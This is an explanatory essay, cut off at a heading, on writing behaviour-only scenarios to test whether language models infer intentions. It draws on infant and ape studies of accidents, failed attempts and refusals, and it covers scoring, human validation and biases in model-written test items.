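People reasonably use words as evidence of intentions, since speakers usually have a reason for their choice of words, so sensitivity to wording is not always a fault. Hu and colleagues discuss a story in which a hard drive "confusingly" has the wrong label. The word leads readers to expect that somebody will be confused, although the character's boss has told her to ignore the label. The researchers think people may be better than models at ignoring such a hint when they know they are taking a test, but the hint is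 a normal part of communication.

A cue-only score of 91% therefore points to a flaw in the invented test, not in the model. A model that scored 50% when given only cues such as "accidentally dropped" would be worse at understanding English and no better at reading behaviour.

Stripping out every informative word can also make a test less useful, because the stories get longer and stranger, and some no longer have an answer. A test of how well an assistant understands its users should keep what the user says and remove only what a narrator adds, since much of the evidence the assistant will have in use is verbal. For example, if someone writes "I deleted the folder by mistake", they have said that the deletion was unintended, and the assistant should offer to restore the folder without checking the record of mouse clicks for proof.

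## Which behaviours let infants and apes tell an accident from a purpose?

Nine-month-olds and chimpanzees can't learn from a sentence like "I deleted the folder by mistake" that an act was an accident, so researchers who test whether they can tell accidents from deliberate acts have to show the difference in what somebody does. Their experiments therefore show which observable behaviour carries information about an intention, although critics dispute how much the infants and apes understand.

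### The same act, by accident or on purpose

The most direct test shows someone acting deliberately in one case and accidentally in another. Malinda Carpenter, Nameera Akhtar and Michael Tomasello did this in 1998 with infants aged 14 to 18 months. An adult performed two actions on an object, and something interesting then happened. She marked some actions with "There!" and others with "Whoops!". On their turn, the infants copied almost twice as many "There!" actions as "Whoops!" ones.

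The infants were evidently sensitive to something about the adult's intentions, but they got it from her voice. Her "Whoops!" is the same kind of cue as the man's "Oops!" in the helping experiment. The result is good evidence that infants use such exclamations, but not that they can recognise an accident from the movement alone. An infant who had only learned not to copy actions followed by "whoops" would have behaved the same way.

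Tests with apes and monkeys have used silent accidents, with mixed results. *'Unwilling' versus 'unable': Tonkean macaques' understanding of human goal-directed actions* (Canteloup and Meunier, 2017) summarises several of them. In 1998, Josep Call and Tomasello taught chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and three that a marker on one of three boxes showed where the food was. The experimenter then placed the marker on one box deliberately and dropped it on another by accident. All three groups chose the deliberately marked box more often. In 2007, Justin Wood and others reported a similar preference in chimpanzees, rhesus macaques and tamarins, but a 2015 study of Tonkean macaques and capuchins found no evidence that they recognised the goal.

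One negative result is hard to interpret. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) describes an experiment by Daniel Povinelli and others in which one person spilled a chimpanzee's juice by accident and another poured it on the floor on purpose. The chimpanzees showed no preference between the two people. They may not have seen the difference, or they may have seen it and not cared, since they lost the juice either way.

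### Trying and failing

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) used failed attempts to test 40 18-month-olds. His laboratory built the five toys so that no child could have seen them before. Ten children watched an experimenter complete an act with each toy, such as pulling a dumbbell apart, pressing a recessed button with a stick or hanging a loop on a prong. Another ten watched the experimenter fail at each act three times. His hand slipped off the dumbbell, the stick missed the button and the loop fell on the table. He didn't exclaim, comment on the failures or pull a face. A third group watched him handle the toys for the same length of time without attempting the acts, and the last group saw no demonstration.

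Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy, which made 50 trials per group. The children who had seen only failures completed the act in 40 of them, and those who had seen it done completed it in 38. The other two groups completed it in 10 and 12. The children didn't need practice, since 8 of the 10 in each of the first two groups completed the act with the first toy, compared with 5 of the 20 others.

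The failures gave the children two cues, persistence and correction. The experimenter kept trying and missed in a different place each time, bringing the stick down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. The attempts didn't get steadily closer, so a child couldn't find the goal by extending the series, but the button was the one place that all three misses surrounded. Because every failure combined the two cues, the experiment can't show whether persistence would have been enough without correction.

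The children who saw the failed attempts mostly produced the result that the experimenter never reached, though they could have copied his failed movements instead. Toddlers do imitate pointless movements. Of the ten who had watched him merely handle the toys, nine copied at least one, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards.

The failed attempts brought the right parts together, so a toddler who saw the loop close to the prong may have noticed that one fits over the other, without considering what the adult wanted. The group that watched him handle the toys provides some evidence against this explanation, because they saw the stick pass over the button and the loop slide past the prong. The handling matched the failed attempts less closely in the task of putting beads into a cylinder, because the beads came down 10 centimetres away from it. The dumbbell provides the best evidence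 against this explanation, because it has no loose parts to bring together.

Meltzoff used the dumbbell again with 60 more toddlers. Half watched a woman's hand slip off its ends, and half watched mechanical pincers make the same movements. Afterwards 60% of the first group pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of the second. Both groups had watched closely, and no child seemed frightened. Meltzoff concludes that the movements alone didn't suggest the goal and that the toddlers had to see a person making them.

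That may be right, but no group saw the machine succeed. Toddlers might be less inclined to copy machines at all, and then the 10% would be weak evidence about whether they saw a goal in the slipping pincers. The machine also had no face or body, so the comparison doesn't isolate which part of a person matters.

Meltzoff writes that the loop "accidentally" dropped, in quotation marks, and points out that "tried" is an adult's way of describing the scene. He offers "loop falls to one side of prong and then the other side" as an alternative. The toddlers saw no frown and were told nothing like the added sentence about what Kazuha believed.

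### Refusing and being unable

An adult who holds out a toy but doesn't hand it over may be teasing or may be having trouble. In 2005, Tanya Behne and others tested whether infants respond to this difference. An adult passed toys to an infant but sometimes didn't hand one over, either because she was unwilling (she teased the infant or kept the toy to play with) or because she was unable (for instance, she dropped it). Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was unwilling, reaching more or looking away. Six-month-olds showed no such difference, although a 2010 study by Heidi Marsh and others did find one at that age.

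Call, Hare and colleagues had done much the same with chimpanzees and food in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable': chimpanzees' understanding of human intentional action* (2004). When the experimenter was unwilling rather than unable to give them food, the chimpanzees did more to get a response and left earlier. They hadn't been trained to do either.

The design is strong because the experimenters matched refusals with failures that looked fairly similar. According to Tomasello, who took part in the study, the man refused in three ways: he stared at the food, ate it himself or teased the chimpanzee with it. Each refusal had two matching failures, in which the food moved and the man looked in much the same way as in the refusal. To match the teasing, he either dropped the food on the way, so that it rolled back to him, or tried to push it through a hole that was too small. Eating the food looks very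 different from staring at it, while teasing looks rather like fumbling. A chimpanzee that sorted the actions by appearance would put teasing with fumbling, but the chimpanzees reacted to teasing as they did to the other refusals.

The matching wasn't perfect, and the remaining differences are the cues. Food that slips and rolls away moves differently from food that a hand pulls back. A hole that is too small is a visible obstacle, and a man who then eats the food shows that he wasn't about to give it away.

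An obstacle causes a further problem because it changes what the observer can do. Canteloup and Meunier offered raisins to 15 Tonkean macaques through a small hole in a panel. In the unwilling condition, the experimenter moved a raisin back and forth in front of the open hole. In the unable condition, she made the same movements, but a shutter covered the hole and her hand struck it. The monkeys spent 35% of the time trying to grab the raisin when she was unwilling and 14% when she was unable. They begged 1.6 times per trial when she was unwilling and 2.4 times when she was unable.

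A monkey that knew nothing of intentions might do the same, because grabbing at a closed shutter achieves little. Canteloup and Meunier countered that simple frustration wouldn't explain why the monkeys threatened the unwilling experimenter more but scratched and yawned more with the unable one. But their *Correction* (2019) revised the statistics after they learned of errors, and the new abstract mentions only the grabbing and the begging, the two measures that the shutter affects most directly.

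Parrots, capuchins and dogs also react differently to unwilling and unable people. In two preregistered experiments, for example, Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023, *Unwilling or unable*) tracked dogs' movements in three dimensions and found that the dogs were more impatient with somebody who teased them. Many species may therefore share a basic grasp of goals, but animals may also be able to pass the task just by learning which human movements usually end in food.

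### Reaching for one thing rather than another

An outstretched arm may be the easiest cue. *Chimpanzees help conspecifics obtain food and non-food items* (Melis, Warneken and colleagues, 2010) suggests that chimpanzees may need such an overt sign to work out what somebody wants, which fits the chimpanzees' results in the helping experiment.

Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiments tested how infants interpret a reach. An infant watched an actor reach repeatedly for one of two toys until the infant looked less. The experimenters then swapped the toys. In some trials the actor reached along the old path for the other toy, and in others she reached along a new path for the original toy. Infants generally look longer at what seems new to them. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor took a different toy, even though her arm moved just as before. Six-month-olds did too, and five-month-olds showed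 a weaker effect. LaMDA did badly on a text version of this task.

The cue here is consistency. A single reach could be for the toy or for the place where it stands, and the actor's next reach after the swap shows which. Even then, as Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out, an actor who always picks the bear over the ball may want the bear or may be avoiding the ball.

Infants might also have linked the hand with the toy it kept touching, without thinking of a goal. To test this, Woodward showed some infants a rod about the size of an arm, and others an object with digits that moved to grasp the toy. Neither produced the effect. In further experiments, published in 1999, the actor rested the back of the hand on the toy, as if it had flopped there, and infants again didn't respond as they had to a grasp. This is the closest the method comes to showing an accident, and it suggests that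 the shape of the hand matters as well as its destination.

Critics can object that infants see people grasp things all day but hardly ever see them touch a toy with the back of the hand, so the grasp was more familiar as well as more purposeful. The same objection applies to a study by Fumihiro Kano and Call, in which great apes looked ahead to the object that a human hand had been reaching for, even after the object had moved. The apes made no such prediction for a mechanical claw, but they also knew less about claws than about hands.

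One reply is in *Infants' Grasp of Others' Intentions* (Woodward, 2009), which cites experiments in which infants did respond to the goals of unfamiliar things, provided that there were signs that the thing was alive or acting towards a goal. The effect therefore doesn't require a familiar hand, and contact with the toy isn't enough to produce it. The other reply comes from three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for objects and don't show Woodward's effect in its usual form. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo et al., 2023) reports that three-month-olds who first saw an actor reach for the same object wherever it stood expected her to keep reaching for it, but not when her movements were passive. These infants had no experience of reaching, though they had presumably watched their parents do it thousands of times.

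### An odd method, with and without an excuse

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király asked in 2002 whether infants consider why somebody acts in a strange way. They had 14-month-olds watch a woman switch on a lamp by bending down and touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free. Others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later the infants got the lamp. Nine of the 13 who had seen her with free hands (69%) touched it with their heads, compared with three of the 14 who had seen her holding the blanket (21%). Every infant also pressed the lamp by hand at some point.

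The experimenters suggest that infants interpret the same movement differently depending on whether the woman's hands are free. If they are, she must have some reason to prefer her head, so the method is worth copying. If her hands are full, she is using her head because of the blanket, and an infant with free hands has no need to do the same.

The blanket may simply have distracted the infants from what the woman did with her head, as Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) argue in *Rethinking 'rational imitation' in 14-month-old infants*. They gave infants five minutes to get used to the blanket first. According to a press release from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, the share who copied the head touch then rose to about 70%, as high as when her hands were free. If infants had been reasoning about her hands, more time to look at the blanket should have made no difference or lowered the share.

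Motor resonance is another rival explanation, which Sperotto (2012) contrasts with the rational one in *Rationality or Resonance*. Under this explanation, watching an action activates an infant's plans for actions the infant can already carry out. Infants need both hands on the table for support when they lean down to a lamp, so they could match the movement of the woman with free hands to their own, but not that of the woman in the blanket.

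Neither explanation fits an experiment with 12-month-olds, which involved no blanket or head touch. An adult put a toy animal into a toy house through the chimney, with the door either blocked or open. The infants copied the use of the chimney more when the door was open. Chimpanzees raised by humans likewise copied odd actions, such as turning on a light with a foot, less when the demonstrator's hands were occupied, though chimpanzees in a later study failed to imitate at all. So the lamp experiment is weak evidence that infants take constraints into account, and the chimney experiment is somewhat better evidence.

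### Reading behaviour or reading minds?

Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raise an objection that applies to all these studies. Any cue that reveals a goal is visible to the observer, who could have learned what usually follows the cue without thinking about the goal. Canteloup and Meunier describe such a rule for their macaques: when there is a barrier between me and food, I can't have the food. A macaque could use this rule to predict what the experimenter will deliver without considering what she wants.

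The best reply is an experiment that keeps the behaviour the same and varies what came before it. Tomasello describes two such experiments by David Buttelmann and others. In the first, a man twirled a piece of metal on top of a box that held food. Some apes had seen him fiddle with the locks on other boxes and then open them, while others had seen him fiddle with the locks and leave the boxes shut. The first group tended to wait longer, as if they thought he was trying to open the box.

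In the second, a man feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards another bucket of food. Chimpanzees usually hurried over to the bucket ahead of him. But if somebody had just thrown him a clipboard that landed short, in the direction of the bucket, they tended to stay where they were. He stood up in exactly the same way each time, so they couldn't have told from his movement whether he was going for the food or the clipboard.

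A single assumption about goals covers the cases with clipboards, latches, shutters and food that rolls away. A sceptic can instead keep adding rules, such as that people fetch what lands near them, but needs a separate one for each case. This is a reason to prefer the assumption about goals, but it doesn't prove it.

Even if infants and apes recognise goals, it is unclear how much they understand about intentions. Meltzoff thinks the toddlers he tested at least saw human acts as having goals, but he doesn't claim that they saw a mental state behind the act. He also doubts that they consider what philosophers call a prior intention, a plan formed before acting. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* makes the same distinction for dogs, contrasting a plan such as "I will walk the dog tomorrow" with an act such as lying down in the grass. Tomasello goes further for apes,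 and takes the clipboard experiment as evidence that they recognise a person's goal before the person has done much to achieve it.

Several of these experiments held gaze constant, but gaze does help when it comes with a facial expression. In another experiment by Buttelmann and others, great apes predicted that a man would choose an object he had reacted to with pleasure rather than one he had reacted to with displeasure.

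The table lists the cues and, in the last column, studies in which each cue was present and the observers responded to it appropriately. Most of the experiments changed more than one cue at a time, so these results don't show that any one cue would be enough by itself.

| Cue | Example | What it suggests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | A hand slips off the dumbbell, takes hold and pulls again | The person hasn't yet got the result they are after | Meltzoff, toddlers |
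| Correction | The stick lands left of the button, then right of it | The goal is the spot that the misses surround | Meltzoff, toddlers |
| Gaze with expression | A man looks at one object with pleasure and at another with displeasure | He will choose the first | Buttelmann and others, great apes |
| Reach | The hand goes to the same toy after the toys swap places | She is after the toy, not the place | Woodward's 1998 experiments, infants |
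| Timing | A clipboard lands short just before a man stands up | He is getting up to fetch it | Buttelmann and others, chimpanzees |
| Obstacle | The hole is too small for the food | He is failing to hand it over, not refusing | Call and colleagues, chimpanzees |
| Obstacle | Both hands are holding a blanket | She used her head because she had to | Gergely and others, infants (disputed) |
| What the agent does next | The man eats the food himself | He didn't mean to give it away | Call and colleagues, chimpanzees |

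## How can a scenario be written so that it reports only behaviour?

It is best to decide what the character physically does before choosing the words. If a writer starts with "he accidentally drops a clothespin" and deletes the adverb, little else in the scene may distinguish an accident from a throw. Details already chosen for the man's hand, arm and eyes can replace the adverb. The steps below suit items like those in the helping experiment, where the right response depends on whether somebody wants an object back.

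1. On a design sheet that the model never sees, fix what the agent is trying to do in each version and what the right response is.
2. Choose two or three pieces of behaviour that would point an onlooker to that intention.
3. Write the item and its matched control together, with the same objects, length and outcome.
4. Replace verbs that interpret a movement with verbs that report it.
5. Remove exclamations and other reactions that announce the answer.
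6. Ask what the model would do before asking what the agent meant.
7. Have people who did not write the item judge both versions.

### The design sheet

The design sheet can include words like "accidentally" because only the people who run the test will read it. This is a possible sheet for the clothespin task, in which a man hanging up towels either accidentally drops a pin or throws it down.

| | Accident | Deliberate act |
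|---|---|---|
| What he is trying to do | Fasten the towel with the pin | Get the pin onto the floor |
| As the pin leaves his hand | His fingers close too late | His arm swings, then his fingers open |
| Afterwards | His arm goes towards the pin, twice | His arm goes towards the towel, twice |
| Where the pin ends up | On the floor, across the line from him | On the floor, across the line from him |
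| Right response | Hand him the pin | Leave it there |

A scenario that reports only behaviour can convey intention through timing, reach and persistence, cues that also helped infants and apes in live experiments. A single cue usually has another explanation. For example, a man may stretch out an arm to steady himself. But every extra cue lengthens the story and needs a counterpart in the control, so two or three is a reasonable compromise.

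The control needs more careful writing than the accident. In the live control that Warneken and Tomasello describe, the man threw the pin and did not reach for it. A written version of this control would be shorter than the accident, so a model could tell the two apart by length. To prevent this, the man on this sheet moves his arm in both versions. He should also look at the pin in both, as he did in the live sessions.

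### From "accidentally drops" to a hand and a pin

The first draft stays close to the published description. In the accident scenario, "he accidentally drops a clothespin on the floor and unsuccessfully reaches for it". In the control, "he intentionally throws a clothespin on the floor and does not reach for it". The words "accidentally" and "intentionally" state the answer, and "unsuccessfully" reveals that he had a goal and failed to achieve it.

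Without those adverbs, the second draft reads "he drops a clothespin on the floor and reaches for it" and "he throws a clothespin on the floor and does not reach for it". The draft no longer states his intentions, but the verbs still imply them. "Drops" suggests an accident, "throws" strongly implies a purpose, and "reaches for" identifies the pin as his goal.

The third draft replaces the first pair of verbs. In both versions "a clothespin leaves his hand and lands on the floor", and then the man either "reaches for it" or "does not reach for it". "Reaches for" still implies a goal. The negative is also a cue, though it is easy to overlook. The man also doesn't whistle or sit down, but the narrator mentions only the missing reach, because it bears on the answer.

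In the fourth draft, he "extends his arm towards it" or "extends his arm towards the towel". "Towards" states a direction but not a goal, since people also extend an arm towards something to point at it. Readers will still suspect he wants the pin, but now they have to infer it from where his arm goes. This draft also removes the negative, since both versions report a movement that happened.

This draft has a new fault, though. The control now fits a man who lost hold of his pin and carried on with the towel just as well as a man who threw it, because the writer removed every detail of how the pin left his hand along with the loaded verbs. The fifth draft restores those details as descriptions of movement.

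| Accident | Deliberate act |
|---|---|
| A man stands at a washing line with a towel over it. He holds a clothespin against the towel. | A man stands at a washing line with a towel over it. He holds a clothespin against the towel. |
| The pin turns between his finger and thumb and leaves his hand, and then his fingers close. | The pin moves back past his shoulder in his hand, then forward, and then his fingers open. |
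| It lands on the floor on the far side of the line, and he looks at it. | It lands on the floor on the far side of the line, and he looks at it. |
| He extends his arm towards the pin twice, and both times his fingers stop a hand's width from it. | He extends his arm towards the towel twice, and both times his fingers move down the front of it. |

Each version has 72 words. In both, the pin is the grammatical subject when it leaves his hand, because starting that sentence with "he" in only one version would hint at which man acted on purpose. The last sentence of the accident version gives a distance because the more natural phrase, "stop short of it", would imply that he was aiming at the pin. Naming the fingers, hand and arm also helps readers picture the same scene. *Bridging Gaps in Panthera leo Ethograms*, a 2026 review of published descriptions of lion behaviour, found that leaving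 out body parts made definitions less clear.

Some hints of intent remain. Holding a pin against a towel suggests that the man is about to fasten it, but he does this in both versions, so it doesn't help a reader tell them apart. The accident version gives the distance between his fingers and the pin, while the control version describes his fingers moving down the towel, so an alert reader can tell which object matters in each. No redraft can remove this hint, because the writer has to report where his arm goes.

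A text version of the whole live session would include the man's complaint (in the marker task, "Oh, my marker!"), which he makes only in the accident version. The story can stop before he speaks. When Warneken and Tomasello tested 14-month-olds in 2007, 71% of the helping acts came in the first ten seconds, while the man was looking only at the object.

### Asking for a response first

After the story, the model could read: "You are standing next to the pin. Write what you do in the next ten seconds. You may do nothing." The last sentence gives the model the option of doing nothing, which the LaMDA conversation lacked. Live helping is easy to score, and Warneken and Tomasello's two coders agreed perfectly on whether a child had helped. Written replies are harder to score. A model may answer that it would ask the man whether he wants the pin, which is sensible when the evidence is mixed,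 so the tester should decide in advance how to count that answer.

Questions about the man's intention come afterwards, starting with an open one, such as "What was he trying to do?" A choice between "on purpose" and "by accident" comes last, since it reveals what the test is about. Tong and colleagues describe a task in which the model must analyse a character's intention and predict what he will do next. Mentioning the intention may help the prediction, much as the reminders in SimpleToM did, so the two questions are better asked separately.

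### What removing the words costs

A scenario without intent cues is usually less clear than one with them, and odds can show by how much. Each cue multiplies the odds that the pin fell by accident:

odds after the cue = odds before it × *P*(cue | accident) / *P*(cue | deliberate act)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a reader starts at even odds between an accident and a throw, and a man is eight times as likely to extend his arm towards the pin after an accident as after a throw. When the reader learns that he extended his arm, the odds of an accident rise to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. The reader then learns that the man's face did not change, which is half as likely after an accident as after a throw. The odds drop to 4 to 1, or 80%.

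| What the reader learns | Times as likely after an accident | Odds of an accident | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| His arm extends towards the pin | 8 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| His face does not change | ½ | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| His arm extends towards the pin again | 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

If the narrator adds that the pin fell "accidentally", and readers treat that word as 1,000 times as likely after an accident, the odds of an accident rise from 4:1 to 4,000:1, and the arm and the face hardly matter. Removing the word takes readers from near certainty back to 80%. A writer who wants a higher probability can do so better by adding a second extension of the arm than by using a milder word such as "slips". The second extension raises the probability to 92% and still leaves the reader to work out what it means. Behaviour isn't a leak, however far it moves the odds,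 because using it is the skill under test.

The factors can be multiplied only if each one accounts for the earlier cues. A man who extends his arm once, for whatever reason, is fairly likely to do it again, so the second extension gets a factor of 3 instead of another 8.

Even odds are also unrealistic here, because people hanging up washing drop pins far more often than they throw them. If readers start at 9 to 1 in favour of an accident, they are already 90% sure of one before the man moves his arm, and a model that has learned only what usually happens will get the item right. The test then depends mostly on the control. Its cues must together be 81 times as likely in a throw as in an accident to make readers 90% sure of a throw, which is why it includes the swing of the arm past the shoulder.

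### Letting readers set the answer

The design sheet records what the writer meant, but readers may not be able to work out that meaning from the text. Checkers should not have written the item or seen the sheet. Each should read only one version, because anyone who sees both can spot what changed.

Readers may picture different scenes, or they may picture the same scene and disagree about the man's intention. A question such as "Where did his arm go?" separates the two cases. *Developing Skills* (Hendrie, 2017), a short guide to recording animal behaviour, sets a target of at least 95% agreement between observers scoring the same film. That is a fair target for questions about what happened in the story, but agreement about the intention can be lower without a fault in the description, since the behaviour may be mixed.

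If 19 out of 20 readers call the accident version an accident, the tester can treat "accident" as the correct answer, provided the tester set the threshold (say, at least 18 out of 20) beforehand. If most readers think he threw the pin, the writer should rewrite the item, because it no longer works as one half of a pair. If readers are split, the item can still be useful with a graded answer.

A graded answer should come from ratings and not from counting votes. If every reader thinks an accident 80% likely, all 20 will choose "accident" when forced to pick, and the vote will look unanimous. It is better to ask each of them for a probability and take the average, *r*. If the model gives a probability *m*, its error is

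(*m* − *r*)²

When *r* is 0.8, a model that answers 0.75 has an error of 0.0025. An overconfident model that answers 1 has a larger error, 0.04, but this is still much smaller than the 0.36 for a model that answers 0.2.

Asking 20 people gives only a rough estimate. If 16 of them choose "accident", the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, report that such shares can be unstable. They used pairs of English sentences for which about 20 people had picked the more natural sentence. When they split the judges into random halves, the two halves' shares had a correlation of only 0.54.

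### Hebb's chimpanzees

The most serious objection to describing only behaviour is that it can leave out useful information. *Emotion in Man and Animal*, by the psychologist Donald Hebb (1946), describes a two-year attempt at the Yerkes Laboratories to record the temperaments of adult chimpanzees without any human terms for emotions or attitudes. It produced an "almost endless series of specific acts" in which no one could find any order. Yet the staff could describe each animal quickly in words such as "friendly" or "quick-tempered", and a newcomer who knew those descriptions could handle the chimpanzees more safely.

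The staff attributed the chimpanzee Bimba's attacks to anger and Pati's to hatred, although nobody could reliably tell the attacks apart. The two animals differed in the rest of their behaviour. Bimba was usually friendly and sought contact with people, while Pati had a long history of vicious attacks and rarely made a friendly move. Even an exact account of one attack would have left out everything that distinguished them. A test writer who reduces a scene to four sentences about a hand and a pin risks the same omission.

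Bare description can also become unreadable. *Naming, describing, and quantifying behaviour*, a page for students of animal behaviour, recommends naming behaviour by its structure but prefers "walking" to "alternate leg movement with anteriorad body propulsion". Describing only structure can also miss the quality of a movement entirely, so a gentle push and a rough one may both become "his hand moved forward". In *Observing Behavioral Qualities*, Fagen, Conitz and Kunibe (1997) point out that the quality of an animal's movement can vary while its form stays much the same, and they think trained observers' descriptions of such qualities are useful.

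### Movements and consequences

Research on animal behaviour offers a partial answer. In a 1970 textbook, Robert Hinde separated descriptions of movements, which refer ultimately to muscle contractions, from descriptions of their consequences. A rat may press a bar with its left paw, its right paw or its nose. These are three movements with the same consequence, which is often what the researcher wants to explain. Lecture notes from Reed College (2018) add descriptions of orientation in space.

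The finished clothespin item uses all of these. The fingers close (a movement), the arm extends towards the pin (an orientation) and the pin lands on the floor (a consequence). None of them is a purpose. Anyone watching can see that the pin landed on the floor, whatever the man intended. A writer can therefore avoid intent cues without describing everything in anatomical terms.

But readers can infer a purpose from consequences. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995), in *What Is Behavior?*, argues that no description of behaviour is minimal or unprejudiced. When a rat presses a bar, it also casts a shadow on the floor in front of the cage and perhaps makes the experimenter smile. An observer who reports the bar press but not the shadow has selected one effect, and readers may well assume that the rat intended it. The clothespin item has the same problem because it reports the distance between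 the fingers and the pin.

Perfect neutrality is therefore impossible, but the item only has to give evidence of the intention without stating it. A writer can test each phrase by imagining two witnesses who saw the scene and disagree about what the man was doing. Both would accept that he extended his arm towards the pin, but the one who thinks he was pointing would object to "reached for". Both would accept "walked" and "smiled", so those can stay, while they would disagree about "happy face", another of the student page's examples.

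Hendrie discusses a film, watched by millions, in which a street cat kneads the chest of another cat that a car has just killed. Many viewers thought the cat was trying to revive a friend, but Hendrie points out that kneading is part of cats' sexual behaviour and interprets the film that way. "The cat presses its paws into the dead cat's chest" leaves both readings open, whereas "tries to revive" states an intention that the cat may not have had.

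In *No More Evasion*, O'Connell, Dyson and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about the language of horse riding. A 2007 dressage handbook defined disobedience as a "willful determination to avoid doing what is asked". A horse that won't go forward may be in pain or confused by the rider's signals, but calling it disobedient gives nobody a reason to check. A narrator's verdict in a vignette also removes the reader's need to look at what happened, although the narrator can't be mistaken in the way a rider can.

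Hebb's analysis also supports this reply. He thought that the staff were responding to departures from an animal's usual behaviour, often without knowing it, rather than seeing anger or hatred directly. He also thought that an observer could go back over such a judgement and find the facts behind it. The labels could even distort those facts. People remembered Bimba's attacks as open and provoked, and Pati's as stealthy, but a record kept later showed that Bimba made more unprovoked attacks than Pati and fairly often acted friendly to bring an observer within reach.

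On this account, the two-year record lacked a way of relating each act to the animal's other behaviour, which a story can supply without a label. In the clothespin scenario, the writer could add to both versions that three more towels already hang on the line, each with two pins. This shows what the man has been doing, so a lost pin looks like an interruption and a thrown one looks like a departure from his routine. The writer can often describe the quality of a movement through timing or distance, such as fingers opening one by one over two seconds, though some of that quality will be lost.

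The staff declined to name an emotion more often than they named one. Shorty, for example, would scratch or bite as somebody approached but calm down almost at once if he could examine the person's skin or clothes. After two years, nobody on the staff would name his attitude. Readers and models should likewise have the option of answering that the text doesn't settle what the man meant. Without that option, the tester can't tell a confident answer from a forced guess.

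A four-sentence scenario can show that a man wants his pin back, but probably not that he hates his neighbour, since that took years of observation in Pati's case. A longer story could include more of the history, but it would also test memory.

### Trying the description on somebody else

Students of animal behaviour learn to write such descriptions by practice. In the class that uses *Reed College's Observing, Recording and Analyzing Behavior (2018)*, pairs of students watch a wind-up toy and list five to ten behaviours, each with a neutral name and a short description. Biologists call such a list an ethogram. The handout recommends describing even a likely threat display by its structure, and judging its meaning from the context in which it occurs. It also suggests testing whether another student can use the list, and then revising the descriptions.

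A test writer can check whether the movements are described clearly by asking somebody to act the story out. If the actor playing the control tosses the pin over the line without being told to throw it, the description is clear enough. If the actor looks puzzled about where the pin goes when it moves "back past his shoulder in his hand", the sentence needs work and may well be the weakest in the item. "He throws it" is much easier to read, so a writer might keep "throws" and accept that it leaks intent in a test where only the helping response counts, but that would be a mistake in a test that asks whether he acted on purpose.

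### Items written by language models

Writing pairs by hand is slow, so testers increasingly give a language model a few examples and ask for hundreds more. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral the instructions that crowd workers had followed for SNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses in which purpose clauses gave away the label. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses labelled 86% to 96% of the models' items correctly, compared with 72% of the human-written ones and the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

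Many of the giveaways were words about intentions, such as "trying" and "practicing", which the models added to the scene when asked for something that might be true. Of the Llama hypotheses that contained "trying", 90% were written as hypotheses that might be true. The models also repeated themselves. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and Llama copied the words "Someone" and "catch" from an example in the prompt. These are old models, and Proebsting and Poliak studied their raw output, without the filtering that most published datasets go through. Newer models may embellish less, but their scenarios need the same checks as those by human writers.

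The examples in the prompt should contain no intent cues, because the model writing the scenario may copy them. The model should also get the list of movements from the design sheet but not the intention, so that it can reveal the intention only by guessing it.

Using a second model to check the items is riskier than it seems, because a checker that accepts every label will look accurate when most labels are right. Tang and Qu tested model checkers on grammar, using pairs of sentences in which one was meant to be acceptable and the other not. In 19 of the 348 English pairs, at most half of the human judges chose the intended sentence, so those labels were doubtful. Three models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) also chose between the sentences. They agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but they caught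 only 9% to 20% of the doubtful labels, while a single person caught 47%.

Those percentages are based on only nineteen pairs. In a larger Quebec French set with 112 doubtful labels, the gap was much narrower, at 38% to 46% for the models and 50% for one person.

Tang and Qu had Gemini rate each sentence by itself and flagged the pairs in which the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. Among the pairs that people had no trouble with, ten open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the flagged ones than on the rest. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 percentage points more than removing the same number at random. A later test in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, found the same pattern. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed in the main tests, however.

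The same thing could easily happen with the clothespin, although that story tests intention rather than grammar. A checking model that can't infer the man's intention from his arm will label the story ambiguous, and the tester will delete an item that people understand and models don't. Software can still search for words like "accidentally" and compare the lengths of the two versions, but people should decide whether the behaviour is clear.

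### When to state the intention

Some tests should state the intention, such as tests of how a model weighs an innocent purpose or responds to what its users say they want. It also makes sense to state an intention when a short text can't show it through behaviour, as with a long-standing grudge or a plan for next year.

A version that states the intention is useful in a behaviour-only test too. Suppose a model leaves the clothespin on the floor in the finished accident story. It may have failed to infer that the man wants the pin, or it may have inferred this and not offered to help. The tester can give it the same story in a new conversation with the sentence "He dropped the pin by accident and wants it back" added. If the model now hands over the pin, it probably failed to infer the intention from the man's behaviour the first time. If it still does nothing, better clues about the man's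 arm are unlikely to help.

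## What do models infer from animations and simulated agents?

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a silent film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Most viewers described the shapes as characters with goals. They said the large triangle chased and fought, and the small triangle and the circle tried to get away. The film had no narration, so viewers can't have inferred the chase from a verb. An animation can show how far and how fast something moved without a writer choosing words for it, which the clothespin story could only approximate.

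The review *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that babies only a few days old turn towards simple shapes that start moving on their own or change speed.

Tests for machines use the moving shapes from Heider and Simmel and the procedure from infant research. In Woodward's study, infants looked longer when an actor reached for a different toy. A program has no looking time, so researchers measure how far the events depart from what it predicted.

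### Scoring a program's surprise

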